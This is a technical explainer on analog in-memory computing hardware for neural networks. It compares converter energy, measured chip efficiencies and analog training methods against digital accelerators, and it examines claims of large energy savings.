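An array that digitizes the plus and minus columns separately pays for the ADC twice.

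A resistive cell with conductance G uses V²Gt joules during a pulse of voltage V and length t. Murmann (2021), in *Mixed-Signal Computing for Deep Neural Network Inference*, gives the example of 0.5 volts across a 10-kilohm cell for 10 nanoseconds, which takes 250 femtojoules (fJ). That is almost as much as a digital INT8 MAC at 45 nanometers. A 1-megohm cell would need only 2.5 fJ, but cells with high resistance tend to vary more from one to the next. Many analog designs instead store the weights in SRAM, the digital memory found on processors, and add up the products as charge on tiny capacitors.

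The DAC energy is usually small. In the energy model from *Investigating Energy Bounds of Analog Compute-in-Memory with Local Normalization* (Rojkov, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026), a 4-bit DAC conversion takes about 160 fJ, or 0.6 fJ per MAC if 256 columns share the input.

ADCs cost more, and their cost depends on how many bits they deliver. Murmann maintains a survey of published converters, to which he fits the formula

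ADC energy = 100 fJ × b + 0.001 fJ × 4ᵇ

where b is the effective number of output bits, meaning those that remain useful after noise and distortion. Rojkov and colleagues still use the same constants. They take their model from *Analog or Digital In-memory Computing?* (2024), which checked it against published chips. The table applies Murmann's formula to three output widths.

| Output bits | Energy per conversion (pJ) | Per MAC with 128 rows (fJ) | Per MAC with 1,024 rows (fJ) |
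|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.40 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| 12 | 18 | 140 | 18 |

Going from 4 to 8 bits roughly doubles the energy, but going from 8 to 12 multiplies it by 21, because thermal noise becomes the main constraint at about 10 bits. Random motion of electrons puts a noise voltage on every capacitor, and this voltage is inversely proportional to the square root of the capacitance. Each additional bit requires half the noise and therefore four times the capacitance, which takes four times the energy to charge.

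Actual converters can use far more energy than the formula predicts. Andrulis, Chen and colleagues note that published ADCs with the same basic specifications can differ by orders of magnitude in energy use (*Modeling Analog-Digital-Converter Energy and Area for Compute-In-Memory Accelerator Design*, 2024). Very fast converters also need more energy per reading. A 7-bit ADC that the research center imec presented in 2026 takes 175 billion readings per second at 2.2 pJ each (Silicon Semiconductor, *Imec unveils 7 bit, 175GS/s massively time-interleaved slope-ADC*, 2026). The formula gives 0.72 pJ for 7 bits.

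### More rows need more output bits

Taller arrays spread the energy used by each ADC over more MACs, but they make the sums harder to read. The exact sum of 1,024 products of 4-bit numbers can take up to 18 bits. Digitizing all 18 would take far too much energy, so the ADC has to drop the lowest bits.

Murmann estimates how many bits it must keep. The ADC's range has to allow for a very large sum, and the largest possible sum grows in proportion to the number of rows. Typical sums vary much less, because high and low products partly cancel, and their spread grows only with the square root of the number of rows. Quadrupling the rows therefore halves the typical signal relative to the range, and reading it equally well takes one more bit. With Murmann's assumptions, the ADC needs about

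output bits = input bits + ½ log₂ R

Combining the two formulas shows how much taller arrays save:

| Rows | Output bits, 4-bit inputs | ADC energy per MAC (fJ) | Output bits, 8-bit inputs | ADC energy per MAC (fJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 7 | 11 | 11 | 83 |
| 256 | 8 | 3.4 | 12 | 70 |
| 1,024 | 9 | 1.1 | 13 | 67 |
| 4,096 | 10 | 0.5 | 14 | 66 |

Adding rows to an array spreads the energy of each ADC conversion over more MACs. In a tall array with 4-bit inputs, this makes the ADC's energy per MAC almost negligible. Extra rows hardly help with 8-bit inputs, because thermal noise already sets the ADC's energy, so a conversion shared by four times as many MACs takes four times as much energy.

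Tall arrays also waste capacity on small layers. Andrulis and colleagues modeled an accelerator that added up 128, 512, 2,048 or 8,192 values and read the sums at 6, 7, 8 or 9 bits, respectively. On the largest layers of an image-recognition network, adding more values at once saved energy. The smallest layers could not fill the tall arrays but still needed the extra energy of the more precise ADC. Over the whole network, the two middle sizes used the least energy.

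### Analog and digital MACs compared

For an array of 1,152 rows on a 28-nanometer process, Murmann estimates a total of 3.8 fJ per MAC with 4-bit weights and inputs. His formulas give about 77 fJ at 8 bits. In a later talk, *Mixed-Signal Interfaces and Compute Fabrics for tinyML Systems* (2025), he puts an 8-bit digital MAC on the same process at about 100 fJ, plus 200 fJ for reading and writing the small registers beside it. The 4-bit digital circuit figures below are set at half the 8-bit energy, an assumption in line with the circuit models described earlier.

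| Hardware | 4-bit (fJ per MAC) | 8-bit (fJ per MAC) |
|---|---|---|
| Analog array, model, 28 nm | 3.8 | 77 |
| Digital MAC circuit, 28 nm | 50 | 100 |
| Digital MAC with registers, 28 nm | 150 | 300 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell, whole chip at rated peak | 240 (FP4) | 480 (FP8) |

The analog array's energy advantage over the bare digital circuit is 13-fold at 4 bits but only 1.3-fold at 8 bits. Murmann concludes that it is difficult for analog arrays to compete with digital arithmetic above 6 or 7 bits. The analog figures leave out the memory that holds the inputs and all digital processing of the results, so they aren't directly comparable with the Blackwell figures.

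An earlier estimate was less favorable to analog hardware. In *Analog/Mixed-Signal Hardware Error Modeling for Deep Learning Inference*, Rekhi, Zimmer and colleagues (2019) added simulated analog errors to ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. They found that keeping the accuracy loss below 0.4% would take at least about 300 fJ per MAC. In their model, once thermal noise sets the ADC's energy, changing the number of rows and output bits cannot save energy without losing accuracy. Blackwell's FP4 rating now implies less energy per MAC than that minimum, although ResNet-50 might not keep its accuracy in FP4 either.

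Floating-point formats are less suited to analog arrays than integers are. A column adds its currents on a single scale, so a conventional array has to convert floating-point numbers to integers first. FP4 values need 4 bits plus a sign as integers, because they are multiples of 0.5 up to 6. FP8 (E4M3) values need 18 bits plus a sign, because they are multiples of 2⁻⁹ up to 448. Rojkov and colleagues propose a cell that multiplies only the mantissas and then applies the exponent with a switchable capacitor. In their model of a 32 × 32 array, this reduces the energy of FP4 operations by 23% and makes a 6-bit floating-point format practical at 29 fJ per operation.

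Block scaling creates a related problem because a column cannot correctly add blocks with different scale factors. If the array digitized each NVFP4 block separately, only 16 rows would share each conversion. By Murmann's formulas, the ADC would then use about 38 fJ per MAC, compared with 1.1 fJ when 1,024 rows share a conversion. Using one scale for the whole column would avoid this extra energy but increase the rounding errors.

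### What an efficiency figure includes

Papers on analog chips usually report efficiency in TOPS/W, or trillions of operations per second per watt. One TOPS/W equals 10¹² operations per joule. The figure can describe four different levels of hardware:

| Level | What the energy covers |
|---|---|
| Array | Memory cells only |
| Macro | Array, converters, input drivers and local control |
| Chip | All macros, on-chip memory, digital logic and communication |
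| System | Chips, external memory, host computer and power supply |

*Parallel in-memory wireless computing* (2023) reports 222 TOPS/W, but calculates this from the current through the memory cells and their matching resistors, leaving out the converters. Even a macro figure leaves out the energy for reaching the surrounding memory. Murmann cites a 64 × 64 array whose efficiency fell by a factor of about 4.5 when its designers included that energy.

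One of the clearest comparisons is between two chips that ran a network with 1-bit weights and activations, both built on TSMC's 28-nanometer process with the same amount of memory. One chip added up the products digitally, and the other, from Murmann's group, added them up with capacitors. The analog design cut the arithmetic array's energy by a factor of 12.9, but total system energy fell only by a factor of 3.8, from 14.4 to 3.8 microjoules per image. Arithmetic had used 75% of the digital chip's energy, so eliminating that energy entirely would have reduced the total only fourfold if nothing else had changed.

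Comparing efficiency ratings requires accounting for precision. Murmann describes an SRAM-based analog design whose efficiency is inversely proportional to the number of bits in the weights and to the number in the activations, so at 8 bits for both it is 1/64 as efficient as at 1 bit. Models with very few bits also tend to need more weights for the same accuracy. He cites a 4-bit accelerator rated at 5.5 TOPS/W that uses nearly the same energy per result as a 1-bit design rated at 230 TOPS/W.

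### Measured chips

In November 2026, Narayanan and colleagues compared their flash macro with other recent chips, all with 8-bit inputs. The last column shows their TOPS/W figures converted to energy per MAC.

| Chip | Logic process | Weights (millions) | TOPS/W | fJ per MAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM and Micron, 3D NAND flash, 2026 | 14 nm | 24 | 4.2 | 480 |
| IBM, PCM, speech recognition, 2023 | 14 nm | 8.5 | 20 | 100 |
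| IBM, PCM, 64 cores, 2023 | 14 nm | 4 | 9.76 | 200 |
| RRAM macro, 2025 | 65 nm | 0.06 | 20.7 | 97 |
| NOR flash processor, 2022 | 40 nm | 76 | 5.2 | 380 |
| Digital SRAM macro, 2026 | 16 nm | 0.13 | 62.84 | 32 |

The analog chips use 97 to 480 fJ per MAC, far more than Murmann's 3.8 fJ for 4-bit arithmetic and more than the 77 fJ his formulas give for 8 bits. The flash macro is at the top of that range. One pass through one of its arrays performs about 131,000 MACs and takes about 63 nanojoules, or 120 pJ for each of the 512 column wires. Murmann's formula gives only 18 pJ even for a 12-bit conversion. The rest of the 120 pJ probably goes to the cells, the input drivers, the control circuits and an ADC less efficient than the best in his survey.

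The flash macro was built for capacity more than efficiency. It consists of a 14-nanometer logic chip bonded to a stack of flash memory, and it fits 4.8 million weights into each square millimeter, about 70 times as many as the densest IBM PCM chip in the table. Each cell stores one of 16 conductance levels. The inputs arrive one bit at a time, and each ADC counts how often the column's current fills a small capacitor. Only one layer of the stack computes at a time.

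At 4.2 TOPS/W, the macro's errors are similar to those of a digital calculation with 8-bit inputs and 3-bit weights. Narayanan and colleagues stored all 11 million weights of an image-recognition network on the chip and ran the remaining operations in software. The network classified 95.96% of images correctly on the CIFAR-10 test, compared with 96.39% when run entirely in software. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of 10, accuracy fell from 79.8% to 76.57%. Narayanan and colleagues expect a redesigned logic chip to improve on this prototype, which contains circuits that a product would not need.

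At lower precision, analog macros have been much more efficient. Murmann lists a 4-bit SRAM design on a 7-nanometer process at 351 TOPS/W, or 5.7 fJ per MAC, but its array was very small.

### Accuracy without retraining

Low-precision ADCs save energy, but they can severely reduce the accuracy of a model trained on digital hardware. The usual remedy is to train the model further with simulated analog errors so it learns to tolerate them, which can take billions of tokens for a language model. Karfakis and Gupta instead rearrange each layer's calculation so that the errors reduce accuracy less, without changing what the layer computes.

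The method first subtracts the average value of each input before the array and adds that value's contribution back digitally, so that the array does not use part of its range on a constant. It then applies Hadamard transforms, which also help in NVFP4 training, to spread unusually large weights and outputs over many cells and columns. A large layer needs several arrays, each of which digitizes its own partial sum. The method mixes inputs only within an array, because mixing across arrays would make more of the partial sums hard to digitize.

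They tested the method in simulations of RRAM arrays with 6-bit ADCs, one day after programming:

| Model | Digital accuracy | Analog, unmodified | Analog, with the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (images) | 84.5% | 37.4% | 82.9% |
| Phi-4 (language, 14 billion parameters) | 74.4% | 27.0% | 72.2% |

By Murmann's formula, a 6-bit conversion takes 0.6 pJ, compared with 18 pJ at 12 bits. If the results hold on real chips, developers could run existing models on arrays with low-energy ADCs. But a loss of 2 percentage points is still noticeable, and the transforms add some digital work to every layer.

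### Claims of hundredfold gains

In *Towards Exact Gradient-based Training on Analog In-memory Computing*, Wu, Rasch and colleagues (2024) write that an IBM chip achieved 280 times the efficiency and 100 times the throughput of "the most-recent GPUs". The accuracy they quote, 92.81% on CIFAR-10, identifies it as the 64-core PCM chip. Narayanan and colleagues' table lists that chip at 9.76 TOPS/W with 8-bit inputs, about 3.5 times the H100's rated INT8 efficiency. For the chip to be 280 times as efficient as a GPU, the GPU would have to reach only 0.035 TOPS/W, one fortieth of the H100's rated BF16 efficiency. The claim therefore cannot come from comparing the chip's measured efficiency with a recent GPU's rated peak.

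Another widely cited range is 40 to 140 times the energy efficiency of NVIDIA's A100, the predecessor of the H100. Karfakis and Gupta trace it to a 2023 study of a proposed accelerator design. The range covers a whole system, which makes it more relevant than a macro rating, but it is a projection rather than a measurement and assumes that the model fits on the hardware.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States*, make a more modest comparison between analog chips at 210 and 30 TOPS/W and commercial digital accelerators that had leveled off at about 10 TOPS/W. The 30 TOPS/W figure refers to a 16-nanometer chip with a 4 × 4 grid of cores that combines analog arrays with digital processing next to the memory. Jia, Ozatay and colleagues (2021) presented it in *A Programmable Neural-Network Inference Accelerator Based on Scalable In-Memory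 Computing*. The digital figure is out of date, at least for 4-bit arithmetic, since NVIDIA's ratings imply 10.7 TOPS/W for Blackwell Ultra and 15 to 19 for Rubin.

Li and colleagues also put the energy of a full matrix-vector multiplication at tens of femtojoules, citing Murmann, but his paper gives a few femtojoules for a single 4-bit MAC. An array with 1,152 rows and 256 columns performs about 295,000 MACs in a full multiplication, which at that rate would take roughly 1.1 nanojoules, tens of thousands of times Li and colleagues' figure.

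### The case for weights that never move

Advocates of analog computing argue that its main advantage is keeping the weights in place, rather than using less energy for arithmetic. The energy figures are consistent with this when a chip runs a model for one user at a time. To produce each token, a digital chip has to read every active weight from memory, and it uses each one only once. At 5 pJ per bit, reading an 8-bit weight from DRAM takes 40 pJ. The analog chips in the table use 0.1 to 0.5 pJ for the whole MAC, about 80 to 400 times less, so hundredfold savings are possible for this part of the work.

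The advantage shrinks when the digital chip processes many tokens together, because it reads each weight once for all of them. DRAM energy falls to 0.16 pJ per MAC with 256 tokens and to 0.01 pJ with 4,096. Training processes thousands of tokens at once, so digital chips already use little energy per MAC to fetch weights from DRAM.

Keeping the weights in place also requires enough cells for the whole model. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest programmable resistive crossbars hold about a million parameters each, and that chips combining several of them hold fewer than 100 million. A model with 2 trillion parameters would need more than 20,000 such chips. The model's weights would fit on about 0.4 square meters of silicon at the density of the new flash macro, compared with 30 square meters at that of IBM's densest PCM chip. SRAM takes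 up so much space that arrays using it usually have to reload weights, so they lose part of the advantage of keeping weights in place.

Digital chips can keep their weights in place too. Wright and colleagues describe a chip from the startup Taalas with an 8-billion-parameter language model wired permanently into its circuits. The chip reportedly uses about a tenth of the power of a GPU running the same model and is about ten times as fast. Nobody can change the weights after manufacturing, so the chip can't be used for training.

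### The case against analog arrays

Skeptics argue that the converters and digital support circuits use most of the energy the array saves. *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026) cites an influential analysis of the ISAAC design, in which these circuits used about half of each tile's energy, with ADCs the largest consumer. On that estimate, eliminating all these circuits would only double the tile's efficiency. Murmann's formulas suggest that the converters need not be a serious obstacle for tall arrays with 4-bit inputs, but that they become one at 8 bits or when the array is too small to spread each conversion over many multiplications.

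The parts of a model that cannot run on a crossbar limit the gain further. Attention multiplies two matrices that both change with every input, so these products usually run on digital circuits. Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025), in *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, warn that this digital work and the conversions between analog and digital signals can dominate a system's energy if only a fraction of the model runs on crossbars. If analog arrays cut the energy of 80% of the work by a factor of 20, total energy would fall to 24% of its original value, a gain of only about a factor of four.

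Digital chips have also improved faster than the measured analog chips, partly by switching to shorter formats. IBM's PCM chip reached 20 TOPS/W in 2023, about seven times the H100's rated INT8 efficiency, but only 2.4 times Blackwell's in FP4 and about the same as Rubin's. The comparison favors the analog chip in that its figure covers a single tile, while NVIDIA's cover the whole chip. But it favors NVIDIA in that its figures are rated peaks and its chips use much newer manufacturing processes.

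Newer manufacturing processes may improve analog hardware less than digital hardware, because smaller transistors do not reduce thermal noise. *Fundamental Limits on Energy-Delay-Accuracy of In-memory Architectures in Inference Applications* (2020) finds that SRAM-based arrays have a maximum signal-to-noise ratio, and that in one major type of design this maximum falls as transistors shrink.

Murmann has become more skeptical. In 2021 he thought a five- to tenfold advantage over digital chips might be possible if designers considered the whole system. In his 2025 talk he said that analog macros "tend to be one-trick ponies", efficient mainly for large multiplications of a fixed size. He also said his group's next chip would use fully digital arithmetic, partly because 8-bit digital arithmetic reached the same accuracy with a smaller model.

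Digital in-memory computing keeps the weights close to the arithmetic and needs no converters. Rojkov and colleagues explain that each SRAM cell multiplies its stored bit by one bit of the input, and a tree of digital adders inside the array sums the results. The array repeats this for each input bit, so its energy grows roughly with the square of the precision, as in an ordinary multiplier, while an ADC's energy eventually quadruples with each added bit. The digital SRAM macro in the table uses 32 fJ per MAC with 8-bit inputs and weights, a third of the energy of the best analog chip there. But it holds only about 131,000 weights, and the 32 fJ excludes the energy for reloading them. Floating-point numbers are also a weakness. One digital design was 5.5 times less efficient when every number had its own exponent than when numbers shared one, which suggests that block-scaled formats would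 suit this hardware well.

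## Training on analog arrays

An array that only runs a model needs its weights written once. In training, the weights change after every batch of data, and analog memory is much harder to write accurately than to read. Researchers have trained small networks on physical arrays and larger ones in simulation. The method that has scaled furthest leaves a third of the matrix arithmetic on digital circuits, which limits how much energy analog hardware can save.

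### Why writing weights is hard

Two of the three matrix multiplications in training suit a crossbar well. The forward pass applies voltages to the rows and reads the columns, and the activation gradient uses the same cells but applies voltages to the columns and reads the rows. The weight gradient is harder because it has to change the values stored in the cells.

Each voltage pulse changes a cell's conductance by a small step. The cell's number of states is its conductance range divided by the size of this step. A cell with 20 states cannot register a change smaller than 5% of its range, and most training updates are far smaller.

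The steps are also unequal. In many devices, an upward pulse has less effect the higher the conductance already is, while a downward pulse has more. In their 2024 paper, Wu and colleagues model the upward step as proportional to 1 − w/τ and the downward step as proportional to 1 + w/τ, where w is the weight and τ is the largest value it can reach. Let τ be 1, and suppose the training data call for 60 upward and 40 downward pulses in every 100. The average movement is then proportional to

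0.6(1 − w) − 0.4(1 + w) = 0.2 − w

The weight stops at 0.2, although the data still push it upward. A lower learning rate does not help, because it shrinks the upward and downward movements equally. In the paper's simulation of a simple fitting problem, repeatedly halving the learning rate kept reducing the error of digital training but not that of analog training.

In this example, the two steps are equal only at w = 0, which is called the symmetric point. Real cells differ, so each has its own symmetric point and drifts toward a different value. Cells also lose their settings over time and wear out with repeated writing. Errors matter more in training than in running a finished model, because each wrong weight affects the next gradient and therefore the next update.

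### Updates made wholly in the array

The fastest way to update the weights is to do it inside the array. For each token, the weight gradient is a table of products xᵢδⱼ, where xᵢ is an input to the layer and δⱼ is an error signal from the backward pass. The circuit sends random pulses along the rows at rates proportional to the inputs and along the columns at rates proportional to the errors. A cell changes only when pulses on its row and column coincide. If a row has a pulse in 50% of time slots and a column has one in 20%, the pulses coincide in 10% on average, so the cell moves by an average of one step every ten slots.

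Every cell updates at the same time, whereas a digital circuit needs a separate MAC for each weight. But *Fast and robust analog in-memory deep neural network training* (Rasch, Carta and colleagues, 2024) reports that accurate training this way requires unrealistically symmetric and precise devices.

The Tiki-Taka family of algorithms works around the asymmetry by collecting the gradients in a second, auxiliary array. The circuit periodically reads this array and transfers the result to the array that holds the weights. When positive and negative gradients balance, the auxiliary cells settle at their symmetric points. If the circuit treats those points as zero, the weights stop changing, as they should. Wu and colleagues' 2024 paper proves that, in its device model, Tiki-Taka eliminates the error that remains with direct updates.

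The original algorithm is still vulnerable to noise when it transfers gradients between arrays. *Enabling Training of Neural Networks on Noisy Hardware* introduced a second version, TTv2, which adds up the readings digitally and sends a pulse to a weight only when the total reaches a threshold. This allows training with cells that are noisier and have fewer states. However, TTv2 requires knowing each auxiliary cell's symmetric point, and Rasch and colleagues found that errors of a few percent in these reference values significantly reduced accuracy.

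Two training algorithms, c-TTv2 and AGAD, address errors in the reference values. c-TTv2 periodically reverses the sign of the gradients. If the true gradient is g and the reference is off by o, the circuit first reads g + o. After the reversal it reads −g + o, which it converts to g − o. The sum is 2g, so the offset cancels. c-TTv2 tolerates reference errors of up to about 25%. AGAD takes its reference from a running average of the auxiliary array's own readings, so it needs no stored reference values. *Dynamic Symmetric Point Tracking* (2026) addresses the same problem by estimating the symmetric points during training.

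Physical tests of these algorithms remain small. *Implementation of offset corrected AGAD algorithm on 130-nm CMOS technology–based RRAM array* (Lee, Solomon and colleagues, 2026) reports the first run of AGAD on a physical array. The array learned a set of target weights, a much easier task than training a network, and reached a final loss of 0.005. Each cell has four transistors to prevent a pulse from disturbing neighboring cells, which makes it about four times as large as a cell with one transistor.

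### Training with few conductance states

Earlier studies estimated that accurate training requires about 256 states, or 8 bits. Li and colleagues found that training a small digit-recognition network with the original Tiki-Taka algorithm failed to converge with 20 or fewer states. This is a problem for RRAM, one of the easiest analog memories to manufacture, which typically has only about 16.

The threshold depends on the algorithm, however. Li and colleagues' own method, residual learning, represents each weight with several arrays, much as a decimal number uses several digits. The first array learns a coarse value. The next learns the remaining error on a finer scale, and so on. With a scale factor γ between arrays, the combined weight is

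W = W₀ + γW₁ + γ²W₂ + …

The table compares residual learning on eight arrays with TTv2 and with a method that computes the weight gradient digitally. The results come from simulated training of ResNet-34, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-100, with the network's later layers on analog arrays.

| Conductance states | TTv2 | Residual learning | Digital weight gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11.3% | 69.6% | 70.3% |
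| 16 | 65.2% | 72.2% | 73.2% |

Analog cells with only four states can support training if the algorithm stores the missing precision elsewhere. Residual learning stores it in additional analog cells, so every forward and backward pass has to read more arrays.

### Analog passes with digital weight gradients

*Mixed-Precision Deep Learning Based on Computational Memory* (Nandakumar, Le Gallo and colleagues, 2020) introduced the digital-gradient method for PCM. Analog arrays carry out the forward pass and compute the activation gradient, while digital circuits compute the weight gradient and add up the updates. A cell receives a pulse only when its accumulated update reaches one conductance step. If the step is 0.002 and each update is 0.0005, three updates stay in digital memory and the fourth triggers a pulse.

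Batching the updates also reduces wear on the arrays. The reference run, at 83 trillion tokens, would need 83 trillion array updates if it updated the weights after every token, but at most 170 million with batches of about 490,000 tokens.

Wu, Gokmen and colleagues (2026) reported the largest test of this approach so far in *Making Analog Training Scale*. They simulated language-model training with IBM's analog hardware toolkit, using a device model based on measurements of lithium-ion electrochemical memory (ECRAM). They trained five Transformers with 6.8 to 123.6 million parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. All large weight matrices were on simulated arrays, but attention products, normalization and the optimizer stayed digital.

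Three changes made the older method work on these models:

- The optimizer is AdamW, which adapts the size of each weight's updates and is standard for language models. Because it runs digitally, it can be as complex as in ordinary training.
- A scale factor separates the weights from the conductances. Wider layers need smaller initial weights, which could otherwise fall below one conductance step.
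- The circuit divides each input vector by its largest value so that it fills the DAC's range. It also sets the ADC's range according to the layer's width, and repeats a reading with smaller inputs if the output exceeds that range.

The circuit does not check each write. The next forward pass uses whatever conductance the pulse produced, so later gradients can correct some of the error.

| Parameters (millions) | Older method, loss | New method, loss | Digital training, loss | Gap between new method and digital |
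|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8 | 10.77 | 6.61 | 6.35 | 4.1% |
| 16.0 | 10.85 | 5.62 | 5.30 | 6.1% |
| 29.9 | 10.83 | 4.87 | 4.55 | 7.0% |

The older method barely improved on random guessing, which would give a loss of 10.82 with the model's 50,257 possible tokens. With the new method, loss fell in proportion to N^−0.231 across all five model sizes, where N is the number of parameters, compared with N^−0.238 for digital training. These exponents imply that the relative gap between the two grew by only about two percentage points over that range, so it probably stopped widening in the larger models.

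Even with a gap of 7%, the analog model with 30 million parameters performs like a digital model about 25% smaller, according to the digital fit. Since the number of tokens grows with the number of parameters, analog training would need about 1.8 times as many operations to match digital training. This estimate applies only near the tested sizes. The fits leave out the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove, and each model was trained only once, so the difference between the exponents could be noise.

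Most of the gap seems to come from reading the arrays rather than writing to them. In smaller experiments on Shakespeare's text, Wu and colleagues simulated perfect converters and noise-free reading, which eliminated at least 70% of the gap at every model depth. Reducing the ADC to 4 bits did far more damage than reducing the DAC to 4 bits. The main experiments used 16-bit DACs and 9-bit ADCs, and Wu and colleagues did not estimate the energy these would need. They also set no limit on array size, although a real chip would have one.

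They tested several kinds of memory on the same text, using an eight-layer model and a version of the method without the custom ADC ranges. The table combines the results with a survey of devices in which Li and colleagues judge whether manufacturers can make each type reliably.

| Memory | Approximate states | Mature manufacturing | Loss above digital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium-ion ECRAM | 1,000 | No | 1.2% |
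| Capacitor | 400 | Yes | 1.5% |
| Metal-oxide ECRAM | 7,100 | No | 2.0% |
| RRAM, optimized material | 21 | Yes | 11% |
| RRAM, hafnium oxide | 4 | Yes | 23% |
| PCM | 200 | Yes | 51% |

The number of states does not determine the result by itself, since PCM did worst even though it had 200 states. The most accurate device is hard to manufacture. Capacitors are nearly as accurate and are easy to make, but they take up more space and gradually lose their charge.

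### Do weight gradients tolerate 8 bits?

Wu and colleagues partly base their case for computing the weight gradient digitally on an experiment with ordinary digital training. Rounding a small model's weights or activations to FP8 hardly affected its final loss, but rounding its gradients to FP8 severely damaged training. This appears to contradict the successful training of much larger models in FP8 and FP4.

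Digital FP8 training rounds only the inputs to the weight-gradient multiplication and keeps the sums and the result in high precision. Wu and colleagues also kept the sums in FP32, but they rounded the error signals entering each layer to FP8, and they rounded the finished weight gradient to FP8 before the optimizer used it.

A lack of gradient scaling may explain much of the damage. Digital recipes scale gradients to fit the format, but Wu and colleagues don't mention doing so in this experiment. Their loss is an average over 16,384 tokens, so no entry in the error signal at the model's output can exceed 1/16,384, or about 0.00006. Without scaling, E4M3 rounds everything below about 0.001 to zero, so the whole error signal would be lost before it reached the first layer of the backward pass.

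In a second experiment, which gives stronger evidence about sums, Wu and colleagues replayed the additions for individual weight gradients and rounded the running sum after every step. The contributions of different tokens to a weight gradient often nearly cancel. If two contributions are 10 and −9.9, the correct sum is 0.1, but E4M3 rounds −9.9 to −10 and the sum becomes zero. With strong cancellation, FP8 sums quickly became inaccurate, and even FP16 sums had considerable errors.

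The weight gradient therefore needs a precise accumulator, but its inputs can be low-precision. A memory cell that can only be adjusted in coarse steps is a poor accumulator, which is a good reason to add up gradients digitally. The digital circuit can still save energy by using FP8 or FP4 multipliers.

### The threefold ceiling on energy savings

If the weight gradient, a third of the operations, stays digital and the analog arrays use 1/k as much energy per operation for the other two thirds, the remaining share of the arithmetic energy is

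1/3 + 2/(3k)

For k = 100 this is 0.34, a 2.9-fold saving. Even if the analog passes used no energy, the saving could not exceed threefold. This ceiling is calculated from operation counts and is not a published measurement. It assumes that the weight gradient is computed digitally, in the same format and on the same hardware as in the all-digital run.

Attention lowers the ceiling, since its constantly changing matrices keep that work digital. If attention adds a fraction a to the other operations, the remaining energy share becomes

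(1/3 + 2/(3k) + a) ÷ (1 + a)

At a model width of 8,192, a is about 1/8 with 8,192 tokens of context and about 1 with 64,000.

| Energy advantage of analog passes (k) | No attention | a = 1/8 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| No limit | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

In Wu and colleagues' largest model, attention accounts for about 13% of all operations, which puts the maximum saving at 2.4-fold.

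Current hardware is far below k = 100. The most efficient of the measured analog chips with 8-bit inputs uses 97 fJ per MAC. Relative to Blackwell's rated peak, k is about 5 for FP8 and 2.5 for FP4, which would reduce energy about 2.1-fold and 1.7-fold before accounting for attention. If analog training also needed 1.8 times as many operations, the saving over FP8 would fall to 1.2-fold, and analog would use slightly more energy than FP4. With those extra operations, even k = 100 would give only a 1.6-fold saving.

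Writing the weights uses energy that the formula leaves out. *Continuous Kinetic Model of Counterion-Mediated Redox Switching in 14-Bit Molecular Memristors* (2026) simulates training a 64 × 10 array to recognize digits. Writing the weights used 2.0 millijoules, about 70% of the total, and reading the array used 0.8.

Large batches make the write energy per MAC much smaller. With Wu and colleagues' batches of about 490,000 tokens, each weight takes part in nearly a million analog MACs between updates. At 0.1 pJ each, those MACs use about 98 nanojoules (nJ), so even a 1 nJ write would add only 1%. Updating the array after every token loses this advantage.

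Only methods that also move the weight gradient into the array can exceed the threefold ceiling. For a small two-layer network, Li and colleagues estimate that training with digital gradients uses 83 nJ per image, including 62 nJ for the weight update. Residual learning cuts the update to 13 nJ but needs about 9.4 nJ per array for the two passes. The total is 51 nJ with four arrays, a 1.6-fold saving. With eight arrays it rises to 88 nJ, slightly more than with digital gradients, although sharing converters between arrays could reduce it.

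The speed advantage could be larger. Rasch and colleagues estimate that accumulating gradients in the array is about a hundred times as fast as accumulating them digitally. Such estimates depend on how much digital hardware accompanies the arrays. Li and colleagues assume only 0.175 × 10¹² FLOP/s of digital compute for each array in their estimate, so a chip with more digital circuits would reduce the advantage.

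### Fine-tuning on analog hardware

Fine-tuning adapts a trained model to a new task and usually needs smaller changes than training from scratch. *Assessing the Performance of Analog Training for Transfer Learning* (Fagbohungbe, Lammie and colleagues, 2025) simulated analog fine-tuning of a vision Transformer with 26.6 million parameters. The researchers trained the model digitally on CIFAR-10, copied it to simulated RRAM arrays with some random error, and used c-TTv2 to adapt it to two or five categories from CIFAR-100. Its accuracy was about 2% below that of digital fine-tuning.

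Low-Rank Adaptation (LoRA) keeps a language model's original weights fixed and trains two small matrices beside each large weight matrix. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) simulated this on Llama-3-8B, with the attention layers' weight matrices in the first six blocks on analog arrays. Each cell had 100 states, and the model was scored on how well its answers to questions matched the correct ones.

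| Simulated hardware | Score |
|---|---|
| Accurate inputs, full method | 47.8 |
| Noisy 7-bit inputs, full method | 43.6 |
| Noisy 7-bit inputs, no correction for unusually large inputs | 24.5 |
| Noisy 7-bit inputs, no accumulation of small updates | 28.7 |

The method also worked, though less accurately, with 20 states when digital memory accumulated the small updates. Even with accurate inputs, the loss on Qwen2.5-7B was 0.79 with 20 states and 0.71 with 100, compared with 0.68 for digital fine-tuning. One generous assumption is that the simulated hardware processes the eight most troublesome input channels without input error.

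The threefold ceiling does not apply to LoRA, because the fixed weights need no weight gradients. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, LoRA's two small matrices, at the rank used in these experiments, would have 65,536 weights in total, or 0.4% as many as the original. Almost all the work in the linear layers could run on analog arrays, even if the weight gradients for the small matrices were computed digitally. Fine-tuning may therefore be a better early use for analog hardware than training from scratch, but this use would do little to reduce the energy of the initial training run.

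### How far the evidence is from frontier training

The largest network trained on physical analog arrays in Wu and colleagues' survey has about 205,000 weights. The survey counts only networks with all their weight matrices on analog arrays. Many of the physical experiments used outside computers or laboratory equipment for part of the training. The largest simulated network before Wu and colleagues' own work had 34 million weights.

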